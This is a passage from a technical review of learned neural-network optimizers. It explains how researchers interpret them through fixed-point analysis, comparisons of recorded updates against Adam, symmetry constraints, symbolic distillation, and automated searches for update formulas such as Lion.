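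Such a line is usually only approximate. In a network trained to output the average of its last two inputs, Sussillo and Barak found what looked like a plane of fixed points. Nearly all of them were only slow points, and the state drifted when the network ran far longer than the task required. If the MNIST optimizer has the same imperfection, the learning rates it stores could drift in runs much longer than 200 steps.

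Momentum is also harder to isolate on MNIST. The first mode runs along the line and changes the learning rate. The second, third, fourth and some later modes shift the update function as momentum does. Maheswaranathan and colleagues interpret this as momentum with several timescales, as in aggregated momentum. A person could write down such a rule, but it would need a coefficient and a learning rate for every mode that matters, and no single mode reproduces the optimizer.

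The strangest difference is in the clipping, where the update function slopes backward for large gradients instead of leveling off, so beyond a certain point a larger gradient produces a smaller step. The researchers saw this in several optimizers trained from different random starts, so it probably isn't an accident of one training run. They do not know what benefit it has, if any. A GRU can produce such a curve because its gates also depend on the gradient, and a large gradient can partly close them. One guess is that the optimizer learned to discount extreme gradients, since MNIST was the only task with random batches.

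### Different rates for different layers

The final mechanism appears in networks with several layers. The optimizer's states follow different paths for different layers, and different paths for weights than for biases, so these groups of parameters get different effective learning rates.

This is surprising because the optimizer has no information about layers. Every copy has the same weights and initial state, so two parameters with identical gradient histories would get identical updates wherever they were in the network. The optimizer can separate the groups only because their gradients differ, for example in size or how much they vary.

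People who use hand-designed optimizers distinguish groups of parameters explicitly, for example by setting a separate learning rate for each layer. The GRU has to infer a parameter's group from one gradient at a time, and it could misclassify a parameter whose gradients resemble those of another group.

The evidence for this mechanism is correlational. The researchers suspect that the line of fixed points on MNIST causes the separation, but they didn't test this by intervening. One possible test would be to move the states of one layer's parameters to the place on the line where another layer's parameters settle, and then measure whether training gets worse. This would resemble Sussillo and Barak's test on the saddle points of their memory network, and would help show whether the separation improves training or is only a side effect of the different gradients. The last layer contains 77,450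 of the MNIST network's 82,250 parameters, so different rates for the other layers affect only a small share of the parameters.

### From parts to a whole

The researchers could not explain how all these parts combine, partly because their measurements left out the way gradients change at every step of real training. They measured schedules with zero gradients and the S-curve with constant ones. The schedule and the S-curve both alter the slope of the update function, so their effects could add up, cancel or depend on each other.

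The plots also do not show how much each mechanism contributes to the lower loss. Running one mode alone answered this for the optimizer that recovered momentum. A comparable test for the better optimizers would be to hand-write a rule with momentum, clipping, a schedule and adaptation, set its constants from the measurements, and see whether it trains as well as the learned optimizer.

The detailed analysis also covers only the best optimizer for each task. Results that the researchers confirmed across random starts, such as the backward slope, are more likely to apply to other optimizers of this type than results from a single network.

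### Larger optimizers

No one appears to have published a comparable analysis of VeLO, Celo2 or another of the larger learned optimizers by December 2026. The closest later work has different aims. Harrison and colleagues used eigenvalues to design an optimizer for stability, not to explain an existing one. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* examines a trained LSTM optimizer through the updates it produced and the paths of the networks it trained, and contrasts this approach with the earlier study of hidden states.

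The method would tell us little about the MLP optimizers. Their state consists of running averages, so the Jacobian would just have the known decay rates along its diagonal. Fixed points do not help explain how the MLP combines the averages, which is the unknown part.

VeLO's tensor-level LSTM has a learned memory that researchers could study, but its inputs include the loss and the fraction of training completed, which change during a run. A researcher could freeze the fraction at 30% and look for fixed points, but in a real run the fraction would rise past 30%, perhaps before the LSTM's state came close to any of them. Sussillo and Barak listed time-varying inputs as a possible extension of their method. Each fixed point would also correspond to an entire MLP that still needed explaining.

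Smaller versions would be easier to start with. The experiments in *Celo* (2025) include a reduced VeLO with 64 units instead of 512 and a bank of 32 MLPs instead of 256. Celo's own recurrent network also has 64 units, a quarter as many as the GRU in the 2020 workshop study.

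## How learned updates differ from Adam's in measured training runs

Researchers can study a learned optimizer without analyzing its network by training a model with it, recording the updates, and comparing them with those of a hand-designed rule. This is possible even for VeLO, whose internal algorithm nobody has worked out.

In the studies below, each optimizer trains its own copy of a model, and its updates change the gradients it receives later. Two optimizers may therefore take different steps partly because they are receiving different gradients.

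### VeLO's step sizes

Metz and colleagues trained two small image classifiers and a small transformer with VeLO and recorded the average size of the change to each tensor at every step. These averages differed by up to six orders of magnitude between tensors of the same model, a spread that none of the hand-designed optimizers they examined produced. Adam and SGD with momentum took steps of fairly even size, both across tensors and over time.

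Some of VeLO's spread probably comes from its design, because the program multiplies each update by the norm of the tensor being updated. A 128 by 128 matrix with entries of about 0.1 has a norm of 12.8, while 128 biases of about 0.001 have a norm of 0.011. This difference alone would make the matrix's steps about a thousand times larger than the biases' steps, which accounts for three of the six orders of magnitude.

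The size of VeLO's steps also followed a schedule. On a small image classifier and a transformer, the steps grew quickly, shrank quickly, grew slowly until near the end of the run, and then shrank again. Nobody had programmed this schedule, though VeLO did receive the fraction of training completed as an input. The first and last phases resemble the usual warm-up and decay, but Metz and colleagues had not seen the slow growth before.

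VeLO also took smaller steps as models grew wider. Across five-layer transformers with widths from 32 to 512, the difference was largest in the middle of training. People make a similar adjustment by hand when they lower the learning rate for a larger model. The multiplication by the norm doesn't explain this, because with common ways of setting the initial weights, wider matrices have larger norms, which would make the steps larger.

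### Why the loss falls just before the end

Metz and colleagues planned runs of different lengths, from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, and the loss fell sharply near the end of each one. This rules out a schedule that depends only on the number of steps taken so far.

The final-loss objective rewards this behavior, as the two schedules for the noisy ravine in the section on meta-training show. Over all 100 steps, their losses are approximately:

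| Schedule | Average loss | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best rate for the next step | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| High rate, then decay | 0.7 | 0.12 |

Meta-training would favor the first schedule if it minimized the average loss and the second if it minimized the final loss. Most of the second schedule's late fall in loss comes from the jitter fading as the learning rate drops. A hand-written schedule with a late decay also produces a steep fall at the end, so such a fall doesn't mean that the last updates are unusually sophisticated.

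### Changing what VeLO receives

In another experiment, Metz and colleagues used VeLO to train an image classifier with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, but gave it the loss on held-out data instead of the training loss it normally receives. The run began much as it did with the training loss. Once the classifier started to overfit and the held-out loss stopped improving, VeLO took smaller steps, and the classifier overfitted less.

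This experiment is stronger evidence than a record of an ordinary run because the researchers changed the input themselves. VeLO's steps depend on the loss values it receives, and here it shortened them when those values got worse. Meta-training never used held-out data, so VeLO had not learned to prevent overfitting as such. A general reaction to a rising loss would be enough to explain the shorter steps. The experiment covers one task and does not show how the LSTM turns the loss into a step size.

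The researchers also recorded the LSTM's mixing coefficients on about 100 small tasks, which gave 35 million data points. On a two-dimensional map of a sample of these points, points from similar tasks lay close together, as did points from similar stages of training. VeLO therefore uses different rules in different situations. However, similar tasks give the LSTM similar inputs, so even an untrained LSTM might produce some grouping.

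### Larger batches

With a fixed number of training examples, larger batches mean fewer updates. This does little harm up to a critical batch size, beyond which the final loss gets worse.

Metz and colleagues trained two small five-layer transformers on 524,288 examples each, with batches of up to 65,536 examples. At the largest batch size, each run had only 8 updates. VeLO's critical batch size was about ten times that of Adam, SGD and SGD with momentum, even though the researchers had tuned the learning rates of those three optimizers for every batch size.

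The advantage did not extend to all models. On four other small models, VeLO matched or beat the hand-designed rules at small and medium batch sizes, but a tuned Adam often did best at the largest. On a transformer with 100 million parameters, VeLO's critical batch size was not meaningfully larger, and it did worse than a tuned Adafactor at very large batch sizes. On the six larger MLCommons workloads, VeLO beat the best of 100 Adam settings on five when the batch was 8 times the usual size. At 32 times the usual size, both did poorly, and VeLO won on only three.

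Momentum and Adam-style gradient rescaling are also known to raise the critical batch size, so the result doesn't show whether VeLO uses a new mechanism or better-adjusted versions of them.

### Why symmetries constrain the gradient

Jan Sobotka, Petr Šimánek and Daniel Vašata compared learned and hand-designed updates in *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*. They started from the fact that some changes to a network's weights do not affect its outputs.

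The function $x^2 + y^2$ is a simple example. It is the squared distance from the origin, so rotating a point around the origin does not change it. At the point (3, 4), the value is 25 and the gradient is (6, 8). A small rotation moves the point in the direction (−4, 3). The slope in any direction is the dot product of the gradient with that direction, and here it is

$$6 \times (-4) + 8 \times 3 = 0$$

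The slope has to be zero because the function doesn't change along the circle. By the same argument, if a continuous change of the weights leaves any loss the same, the gradient of that loss is perpendicular to the direction of the change. Plain gradient descent follows the gradient, so its updates are also perpendicular to that direction, but updates from other rules don't have to be.

Sobotka and colleagues used three symmetries that are common in neural networks:

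| Symmetry | Change that has no effect | Constraint on the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Adding the same number to every output bias before a softmax, which turns outputs into probabilities | The gradients of these biases add up to zero |
| Rescaling | Multiplying the weights and bias into a ReLU unit by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by it | Weight times gradient has the same sum on both sides of the unit |
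| Scaling | Multiplying the weights and bias into a batch-normalized unit by a positive number | The gradient is perpendicular to these weights and bias |

Suppose a classifier gives three categories the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradients of the three output biases are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to zero. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the biases by 0.03, −0.02 and −0.01, so their sum stays the same. Adam's first step with the same learning rate changes them by 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, which lowers their sum by 0.1.

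Nearly every coordinate-wise rule does the same. On the first step, all copies of the LSTM have the same state, so one curve $\varphi$ turns each gradient into a change. To keep the sum at zero, the curve would need

$$\varphi(a) + \varphi(b) + \varphi(-a-b) = 0$$

for all $a$ and $b$. The only continuous curves that satisfy this are straight lines through zero. Any learned optimizer that clips large gradients or compresses their sizes therefore breaks the translation constraint. That it does so is no surprise, and the informative part of the measurements is how much and when.

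### How much the learned updates deviate

Sobotka and colleagues meta-trained an LSTM optimizer of the 2016 type on handwritten-digit classifiers with one hidden layer of 20 units, in 1,000 runs of at most 200 steps. The classifiers used sigmoid units, leaky ReLU units (which let a little of a negative input through), or batch normalization followed by ReLU. They compared the learned optimizer with SGD with momentum, Adam and Lion, after tuning the learning rate of each. They measured the deviation from a constraint as the absolute value of the dot product that would be zero if the constraint held.

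The learned optimizer's deviations were mostly much larger than those of SGD and Adam. They were largest at the start of training, when the loss was also falling fastest. Lion's deviations grew more slowly but eventually became larger still.

This measure depends on both the direction and the size of an update. Doubling an update doubles its deviation, and the learned optimizer also made the largest updates at the start. The deviations for rescaling and scaling also grow with the weights, which may explain part of Lion's gradual rise. The angle between the update and the forbidden direction would have been a better measure of how the rules differ.

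### Does breaking the constraints help?

Sobotka and colleagues then added the deviation to the meta-loss as a penalty. The stronger the penalty, the more slowly the resulting optimizer trained the classifiers. The same happened on most networks not used in meta-training, including one with two hidden layers of 100 units. They concluded that the freedom to break the constraints is important to the optimizer's performance.

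For translation, that conclusion can't be right as it stands, because breaking the translation constraint cannot speed up training by itself. Suppose a program removed the part of every update that breaks the constraint, by subtracting the average change in the output biases from each bias's change and doing the same for the output weights that share an input. The classifier's probabilities would not change, and neither would any later gradient. The LSTM receives only gradients, so the rest of the run would go exactly as before. Penalizing violations slowed training, so the penalty must have changed the rule in other ways, for example by making the updates smaller or the curve straighter.

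Moving along the rescaling and scaling symmetries, by contrast, does change later gradients. If a batch-normalized unit has the weights (3, 4), their length is 5. An update of length 1 that obeys the constraint is perpendicular to the weights, so it increases their length to $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1. Gradient descent can only lengthen such weights, though *Neural Mechanics* (2020) proves that their length would stay constant with infinitely small steps. The longer the weights are, the less a step of a given length changes what the unit computes. A rule that breaks the constraint can also shorten the weights.

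Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the learned optimizer may be moving to equivalent weights from which the next step is steeper, an idea known as teleportation. *Improving Learning to Optimize Using Parameter Symmetries* (Zamir, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies optimizers that learn such moves explicitly and shows that near a minimum they can resemble Newton's method, which uses the loss's curvature. This supports the idea that such moves can help, but it doesn't show that the LSTM had discovered them.

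Adam also has some of this freedom. In experiments on two-layer linear networks, *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) found that a continuous version of Adam has no conserved quantities except in the smallest possible case. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) argues that conserved quantities explain why ECD, a non-adaptive optimizer, trains transformers less well than adaptive optimizers do.

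A direct test would remove the part of each update that breaks the constraint, without changing the trained optimizer's weights. A control would remove an equally long part in a random direction. If training slowed only in the first case, breaking the constraint would itself contribute to faster training.

### Noise in the updates

The researchers also measured how much the updates depend on which examples are in the batch. They compared single-batch updates with the full-data update, or an estimate of it, and looked at two properties of the differences.

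The first property is how common extreme values are. The researchers fitted a family of distributions whose density falls off like $|x|^{-\alpha-1}$ for $\alpha$ below 2 and which becomes the normal distribution at $\alpha = 2$. A smaller $\alpha$ means more extreme values. The learned optimizer's updates had a clearly higher $\alpha$ than the gradients it received, and generally a higher one than the updates of Adam or SGD. The second property is the overall spread, measured along the direction in which the updates vary most. It was smallest for SGD, followed by Adam and Lion, and largest for the learned optimizer.

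These two results are compatible. A change that is 1 or −1 equally often has a variance of 1 but no extreme values. The variance is only 0.01 for a change that is nearly always 0 but reaches 10 once in 10,000 steps. The learned optimizer resembles the first case. Clipping, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found inside similar networks, would have this effect.

The spread also depends on step size, since doubling every update quadruples the variance. The estimates of $\alpha$ also depend heavily on details. Standardizing the pictures instead of scaling them to between 0 and 1 lowered the estimates by about 0.4, while all the estimates for the leaky ReLU classifier lay roughly between 0.5 and 0.9.

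### The resemblance to Lion

Lion, an optimizer found by an automated search over programs, moves every parameter by the same amount and uses a mix of the gradient and its momentum only to set the direction. It resembles the learned optimizer in its large deviations and in how much its updates vary between batches.

Sobotka and colleagues also mixed the updates of Lion and SGD in different proportions. A larger share of Lion increased the deviation from the translation constraint and made the classifier train faster. But apart from weight decay, neither rule uses the parameters' values, so the deviation can't have caused the faster training. A more likely explanation is that a larger share of Lion also makes step sizes more equal across parameters.

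The learned optimizer is not simply a copy of Lion, because its individual updates vary in size while Lion's are all equally large. The learned optimizer's updates were mostly large at first, and the distribution of their sizes gradually came to look like Adam's.

### Different rules with the same record

A record of updates can rule out a proposed description of an optimizer, but many rules can fit the same record. For example, on the loss $x^2/2$ starting from $x = 1$, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves $x$ by 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. A rule that uses only the sign of the gradient, with a preset step size that starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 10% each time, makes the same moves. If the run starts from $x = 10$ instead, the first rule moves by 1 and the second still moves by 0.1. We can tell such rules apart only by changing the conditions of the run, so the experiments with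 VeLO's planned run length and loss input are more informative than its step sizes alone.

The problem also occurs with real networks. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained small image models with ten optimizers, all either SGD or variants with some form of momentum, at learning rates from 0.0000001 to 1. They adjusted each learning rate for the total weight that the optimizer gives to a gradient over time. By this measure, SGD with a rate of 0.1 is equivalent to momentum of 0.9 with a rate of 0.01. After this adjustment, the optimizers' loss curves nearly matched over a wide range of rates, as did their curves for sharpness, the loss's steepest curvature. The curves separated only at high rates, where training is close to unstable. At lower rates, someone with only these curves could not tell whether an optimizer used momentum.

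### Measurements since 2025

Comparable measurements of newer learned optimizers are scarce. Moudgil and colleagues plotted norms during a 50,000-step run on an image transformer. VeLO's curves were unusual, which they attribute to its final-loss objective. Celo2's were similar to AdamW's, but because Celo2 leaves the step size to the user, the similar norms are weak evidence of what its MLP learned. In ELO, Huang and colleagues used the comparison between learned and expert updates only as a training signal, not to measure the finished optimizer.

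The best recent test of how optimizers treat symmetries covers only hand-designed rules. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) started pairs of transformers that computed the same function but whose attention weights were rotated relative to each other. Gradient descent kept the two models equivalent, apart from rounding errors. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention differed by 56%. The experiment tests whether rotating the starting weights only rotates the whole run, which is a different property from the perpendicularity that Sobotka and colleagues measured.

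Singh also sorted nine optimizers by this property and tested how well they recovered a hidden matrix from incomplete measurements. The four that respect the symmetry, including gradient descent and Muon, all reached lower errors than the five that don't, which include Adam and Lion. The task measures whether an optimizer finds a particular solution rather than how quickly it trains, so the result doesn't contradict those on digit classifiers, but it shows that ignoring a symmetry can lead to a worse solution.

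Singh proves that a fixed nonlinear rule cannot respect this symmetry if it treats each entry separately, so the 2016 LSTM should fail the test on its first step. Celo2 would probably fail too, because its MLP processes each entry before the program orthogonalizes the matrix. Nobody appears to have run the test on a learned optimizer.

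## Formulas and restricted designs that can be read

Researchers can get a readable update rule without interpreting the hidden state of a trained network. They can fit a short formula to the network's behavior, search for a formula from the start, or restrict the network so that its outputs have a known meaning. A fitted formula may lose part of what the network learned. A direct search can find only rules that its vocabulary can express, and researchers have to evaluate those rules on tasks that need little compute. A restricted network is less flexible, and the part that computes its outputs is still hard to read.

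### Fitting a formula to a trained network

Zheng and colleagues used the first approach, symbolic distillation, on an LSTM optimizer of the 2016 type that they had meta-trained on small digit classifiers:

1. Run the LSTM on training tasks and record what goes in and what comes out. Each of the 5,000 records holds a parameter's last 20 gradients and the change that the LSTM made.
2. Rescale the inputs so that each has a variance of 1.
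3. Generate random formulas from these inputs and 13 operations, such as addition, division, square root, exponential and tanh.
4. Keep the formulas that predict the recorded changes best, alter them at random, and repeat.
5. Pick one formula from the resulting list, which runs from short and rough to long and accurate.

The random search takes about five hours on an ordinary processor. It only has to describe a rule that meta-training has already found, which is much easier than finding a good rule by trying out formulas in training runs.

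One formula they obtained is

$$\Delta\theta_t = 0.013\, e^{-0.835\,\mathrm{asinh}(t)} \left[\mathrm{erfc}\Big(\sinh(g_t) + \sum_{i=0}^{19} c_i \tanh(g_{t-i})\Big) - 1\right]$$

The formula is easier to read with $\mathrm{erfc}(z) - 1$ rewritten as $-\mathrm{erf}(z)$, which is equal to it. The function erf is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and near zero it is almost a straight line with a slope of 1.13. For small gradients, sinh and tanh leave their inputs nearly unchanged, so the formula amounts to gradient descent on a weighted sum of the last 20 gradients, much like momentum.

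The curve levels off for large gradients, and no step can exceed the factor in front. Without the past gradients, a rescaled gradient of 0.1 produces 11% of the largest possible step, a gradient of 1 produces 90%, and a gradient of 10 produces practically all of it. The tanh limits the contribution of each past gradient separately, while the sinh lets the current gradient's contribution grow without limit. A large enough new gradient therefore always outweighs the history, unlike with ordinary momentum.

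The factor in front shrinks with the step number $t$, from 0.013 at the start to about 0.0011 after 10 steps and 0.00016 after 100. The LSTM does not receive the step number, so if this part of the formula is right, the LSTM must keep track of time in its memory, as the GRU optimizers did.

Under this formula, a parameter could move by at most about 0.06 in total between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so long runs should nearly stall. If the LSTM kept making progress in such a run, the formula would not describe its updates correctly. But readers can't calculate actual updates from the published version because Zheng and colleagues leave out the 20 constants $c_i$.

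### Why a good fit is not enough

The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the recorded updates that the formula reproduces. For the plain LSTM, $R^2$ was only 0.46 on one task and 0.54 on another. On the second task, a search without hyperbolic functions such as sinh and tanh found a noticeably different formula that fitted almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.53.

A poor fit doesn't prove that the network's rule is complicated either, because the search can miss a rule that people can write in a few lines. When Zheng and colleagues tested the method on known optimizers, it recovered gradient descent exactly. For momentum with a coefficient of 0.6, it gave the latest five gradients weights of 1, 0.6, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.12, close to the true values. But on the two tasks used for the LSTM, its best formulas for a version of Adam had an $R^2$ of only 0.25 and 0.31.

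Even a nearly perfect fit would cover only the states in the records. Suppose a network was recorded while gradients were falling slowly, as from 1 to 0.99, and three formulas compete to describe it:

| Formula for the decrease in the parameter | Gradient goes from 1 to 0.99 | Gradient goes from 1 to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1\,g_t$ | 0.099 | −0.1 |
| $0.05\,g_t + 0.05\,g_{t-1}$ | 0.0995 | 0 |
| $0.2\,g_t - 0.1\,g_{t-1}$ | 0.098 | −0.3 |

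The recorded steps differ by less than 2%, but the formulas give completely different results when the gradient changes sign. A formula that uses only the last 20 gradients also leaves out any older information in the LSTM's memory, except the step count.

Replacing the network with the formula for complete training runs is therefore a better test. Zheng and colleagues did this on a digit classifier with two more hidden layers than the one used for meta-training. For an LSTM that had also learned by imitating other optimizers, the average loss rose from 0.19 to 0.33 when the formula replaced it. For four LSTMs with Adam-like inputs, the loss rose by only 0.01 or 0.02. These networks were easier to replace, but their inputs already contained part of the algorithm.

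### Measuring memory and complexity

Zheng and colleagues also used the formulas to compare optimizers. Their first measure, the temporal perception field, is the average age of the gradients in a formula, weighted by the size of their coefficients:

$$\mathrm{TPF} = \frac{\sum_i |c_i|\, i}{\sum_i |c_i|}$$

The average age of the gradients used in an update is 9 steps for momentum with a coefficient of 0.9. For the plain LSTM, the researchers report 25.2 steps, which must come from a window longer than 20 gradients, since the average age over 20 gradients cannot exceed 19. The other measure, mapping complexity, scores the simplest formula that fits the network to within a set error, based on the number of operations, their variety and the number of inputs. The plain LSTM scored 183. A smaller LSTM with the richest set of inputs scored 67 and also reached the lowest loss.

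Both measures depend on what counts as an input. If Adam's normalized momentum is an input, Adam has a complexity of 1 and a memory of zero. So the score of 67 does not mean that the smaller LSTM follows a simpler algorithm overall, but it does suggest that good inputs leave less for the network to learn, and so less for a person to decipher.

### The ResNet experiments

For larger models, Zheng and colleagues distilled the small LSTM with the richest inputs. Its formula is simpler than the first one:

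$$\Delta\theta_t = -\sum_{z}\sum_{\tau} W_{z,\tau}\;\gamma \tanh\!\left(\frac{z_{t-\tau}}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $z$ stands for each of three inputs: Adam's normalized momentum, the gradient divided by the same square root, and a variant of the normalized momentum with adjustable exponents. The rule softly clips each input at a size set by $\gamma$ and sums recent values, weighted by $W$. The search found this form regardless of which of three tasks the LSTM was trained on, whereas for the plain LSTM it found a different form for each task.

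The researchers then kept the form of the formula and meta-trained its constants again, this time on ResNet-50, which has 23.5 million parameters. That would have taken far too much memory with the LSTM. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy was:

| Optimizer | Accuracy of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Distilled formula, before retuning | 91.3% |
| Distilled formula, after retuning | 95.4% |
| SGD, worst of 12 settings | 92.1% |
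| SGD, best of 12 settings | 95.3% |

The formula did worse than every SGD setting in the comparison before retuning and matched the best one afterward. This shows that distillation can supply a good form for a rule, but the constants then need to be fitted to the new task. The result is weak evidence about what the LSTM computed, because the successful rule has different constants from the distilled one. Longer formulas were not better, and one with twice the complexity score reached only 12% accuracy, barely above guessing among ten categories.

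### When distillation fails

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, tested distillation more broadly. They trained networks to replace parts of reinforcement learning algorithms, fitted formulas to those networks, and ran the formulas on familiar and new tasks. To fit the formulas, they used artificial inputs rather than inputs recorded from real runs. Artificial inputs cover more situations, but part of the search for a formula may be wasted on situations that never occur.

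| Trained network | Inputs | Result of replacing it with a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty that limits how far each update changes the agent's behavior | 7 | Similar performance, sometimes slightly better on new tasks |
| Simple learned optimizer | 8 | Poor; one formula produced invalid numbers on new tasks |
| OPEN, an optimizer designed for reinforcement learning | 20 | Failed; the formulas were nearly constant |
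| Two recurrent networks | 19 and 20 per step | Not attempted, since 20 steps would need some 380 variables or more |

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, and a formula that uses many inputs has to be long. The MLP optimizer has 39 inputs, so it would probably be harder to distill than OPEN. The researchers judged even the successful formulas only moderately readable, because the search fills them with constants.

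Goldie and colleagues also distilled the networks into other networks, which are no easier to read. A copy of the same size sometimes did better on new tasks than the original, probably because the copy doesn't reproduce all of the original's overfitting. Copies half as wide were riskier, and copying the recurrent version of OPEN went badly because that network runs over the whole of training.

When there was a good hand-written algorithm to start from, asking a language model to propose improved versions usually worked better than fitting a formula. The proposals came with explanations, but some were hardly new. The best replacement for recurrent OPEN was very similar to Adam, the algorithm the language model had started from. Goldie and colleagues meta-trained each network only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. *SymTorch* (February 2026), which introduces an open-source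 tool for symbolic distillation, described the method as still underexplored.

### Searching for formulas from the start

When a search produces a formula directly, the formula is the optimizer, so there is no network it has to match. In *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Bello, Zoph and colleagues trained a recurrent network to write update formulas. It built each formula in steps, each time picking two quantities, along with a function to apply to each and an operation to combine the results. The quantities included the gradient, its running averages and Adam's complete step. A small image classifier then trained with the formula for five passes through its data, and the classifier's accuracy was the recurrent network's reward. The search took less than a day on 100 processors.

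Many of the formulas checked whether the gradient $g$ and its running average $m$ have the same sign. The researchers selected two:

$$\text{PowerSign:}\;\; \Delta\theta = -\alpha\, e^{\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\mathrm{sign}(m)}\, g \qquad\quad \text{AddSign:}\;\; \Delta\theta = -\alpha\,\big(1 + \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\mathrm{sign}(m)\big)\, g$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of 4, PowerSign moves the parameter by 1.09 if the signs agree and by 0.15 if they don't. AddSign moves it by 0.8 in the first case and not at all in the second. The formulas also show, without any experiment, that both optimizers share the weakness of not limiting large gradients, so a gradient a thousand times larger produces a step a thousand times larger.

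On a larger image classifier with a decaying learning rate, PowerSign reached a final accuracy of 95.3%, the same as plain SGD and higher than Adam's 93.8%. It also slightly outperformed Adam on English-to-German translation. On a small language model, Adam did better, with a test perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 63.3 compared with 64.8 for PowerSign. Bello and colleagues had first chosen the range of settings for that task by experimenting with Adam, which may have given Adam an advantage.

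### How people turned a program into Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched over short programs, which can also change what the optimizer stores. The search started from AdamW and inserted, deleted or altered one statement at a time. Each candidate trained a small model for up to 20 minutes, and the whole search took about 3,000 TPU-days. Starting from AdamW mattered because the best of 2 million random programs was still much worse.

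The result, Lion, takes three lines:

$$c_t = 0.9\, m_{t-1} + 0.1\, g_t, \qquad \Delta\theta_t = -\alpha\,\big(\mathrm{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\big), \qquad m_t = 0.99\, m_{t-1} + 0.01\, g_t$$

Apart from weight decay, which is the term with $\lambda$, every parameter moves by exactly $\alpha$. After a first gradient of 4, the stored average $m$ is 0.04. A second gradient of −0.3 gives $c = 0.036 - 0.03$, which is still positive, so the parameter keeps falling. If the second gradient is −0.4 instead, $c$ is negative and the parameter rises. A new gradient has ten times as much weight in $c$ as in $m$, so Lion can react quickly while $m$ still averages over about 100 steps.

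The search did not produce these three lines directly. Typically, about 70% of the statements in an evolved program had no effect. After a program had removed them, Lion's predecessor still contained an arcsine, a clipping step and a hyperbolic cosine. The researchers deleted the first two because the results were no worse without them, and the third because the next step overwrote its output. They also recognized that dividing $m$ by $\sqrt{m^2}$ gives its sign. Two averaging steps remained, with constants of about 0.9 and 1.1, which combine into one:

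$$1.1\,(0.9\,v + 0.1\,g) - 0.1\,g = 0.99\,v + 0.01\,g$$

The exact constants, 0.899 and 1.109, would have given a decay factor of 0.997 instead of 0.99, making the optimizer's memory of past gradients more than three times as long. Lion is therefore partly a human design, and much of its readability comes from this editing.

The search could also overfit to its small tasks. In many runs, programs kept improving on those tasks while getting worse on a task 500 times larger. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on progressively larger tasks and dropped those that fell behind.

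Lion's advantage over AdamW depended on the model and the data augmentation. On ImageNet, it raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 75.5% to 77.4%, but the gain was 0.65 points with strong data augmentation and 0.1 points on ResNet-50. On language models with up to 7.5 billion parameters, Lion matched Adafactor's prediction error, though the models trained with Lion did slightly better on later tests. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, notes that a readable rule found on small tasks needs careful testing at larger sizes.

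### Searches from 2025 and 2026

Recent searches cost far less. Marfinetz (2025), in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, evolved combinations of seven familiar terms on three small image tasks, which took 13 hours on one older GPU. The best combination was

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \left(0.73\,\mathrm{sign}(g) + 3.63\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{s} + \epsilon}\right)$$

This is Adam's step plus a step of constant size against the current gradient. The learning rate $\eta$ is 0.0012, with a warm-up and a cosine decay. When a gradient is steady, both terms point the same way and the parameter moves by $4.36\,\eta$, or about 0.005, which is about five times Adam's step at its usual learning rate of 0.001.

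On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.697 and Adam scored 0.647. The score is test accuracy plus a small bonus for low training loss. In runs of only 1,000 steps, larger step sizes or the schedule might explain this gain. A run without the sign term would show whether that term helps. Marfinetz ran the evolution only once and did not compare the result with Lion.

In *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules*, Finkelstein and Brum (2026) ran 30 separate searches, one for each combination of three tiny networks and ten functions to learn. In 25 of the searches, they found a formula that beat the best of eight tuned hand-written rules. Four of the five failures were on the largest network. Adam was never the best of the hand-written rules, but its learning rate went no higher than 0.0001, which is small for training runs of ten passes.

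The formulas had no common structure, though four shapes recurred. Two of them are

$$\theta_t = C_1\, m_t + C_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta_t = C_1\, t\,\big(C_2\, m_t + C_3\big)^{C_4}$$

where the $C$s are constants. The search looked for formulas for the new weight itself, not for the change in it, and neither of these contains the old weight. Under the first, all weights approach the same value $C_2$ as the gradients fade. Under the second, they generally keep growing with the step number. Such a formula can score well if its constants happen to suit one function and ten passes, but it would be useless as a general optimizer. The loss values alone would not reveal this, while anyone can see it in the formulas.

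*OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the third recent search, is aimed at language models. It used language-model agents to propose short optimizer programs, test them and criticize the results. The selected program, RS-MR, evens out the rows of Muon's momentum matrix before orthogonalizing it. It then multiplies each block of the update by two numbers between 0 and 1, which are higher where the gradient agrees with the momentum and with the proposed update.

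One line of RS-MR divides the update by a damping factor, meant to prevent overly large steps:

$$1 + 0.3\,\sigma\big(\mathrm{rms}(m^2)/0.1\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ goes from 0.5 to 1 for positive inputs, so the factor always lies between 1.15 and 1.3. It can change the size of a step by at most 13%, and a slightly lower learning rate would do nearly the same. A flaw like this would be very hard to find in a neural network's weights.

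On a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, RS-MR reached 0.798 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. Muon reached 0.803, AdamW 0.898 and Lion 0.920. The runs lasted only 3,000 steps, with about three tokens per parameter, so they compare the optimizers early in training. Li and colleagues know exactly what RS-MR computes, but leave explaining why it beats Muon to future work.

### A network that only weights past gradients

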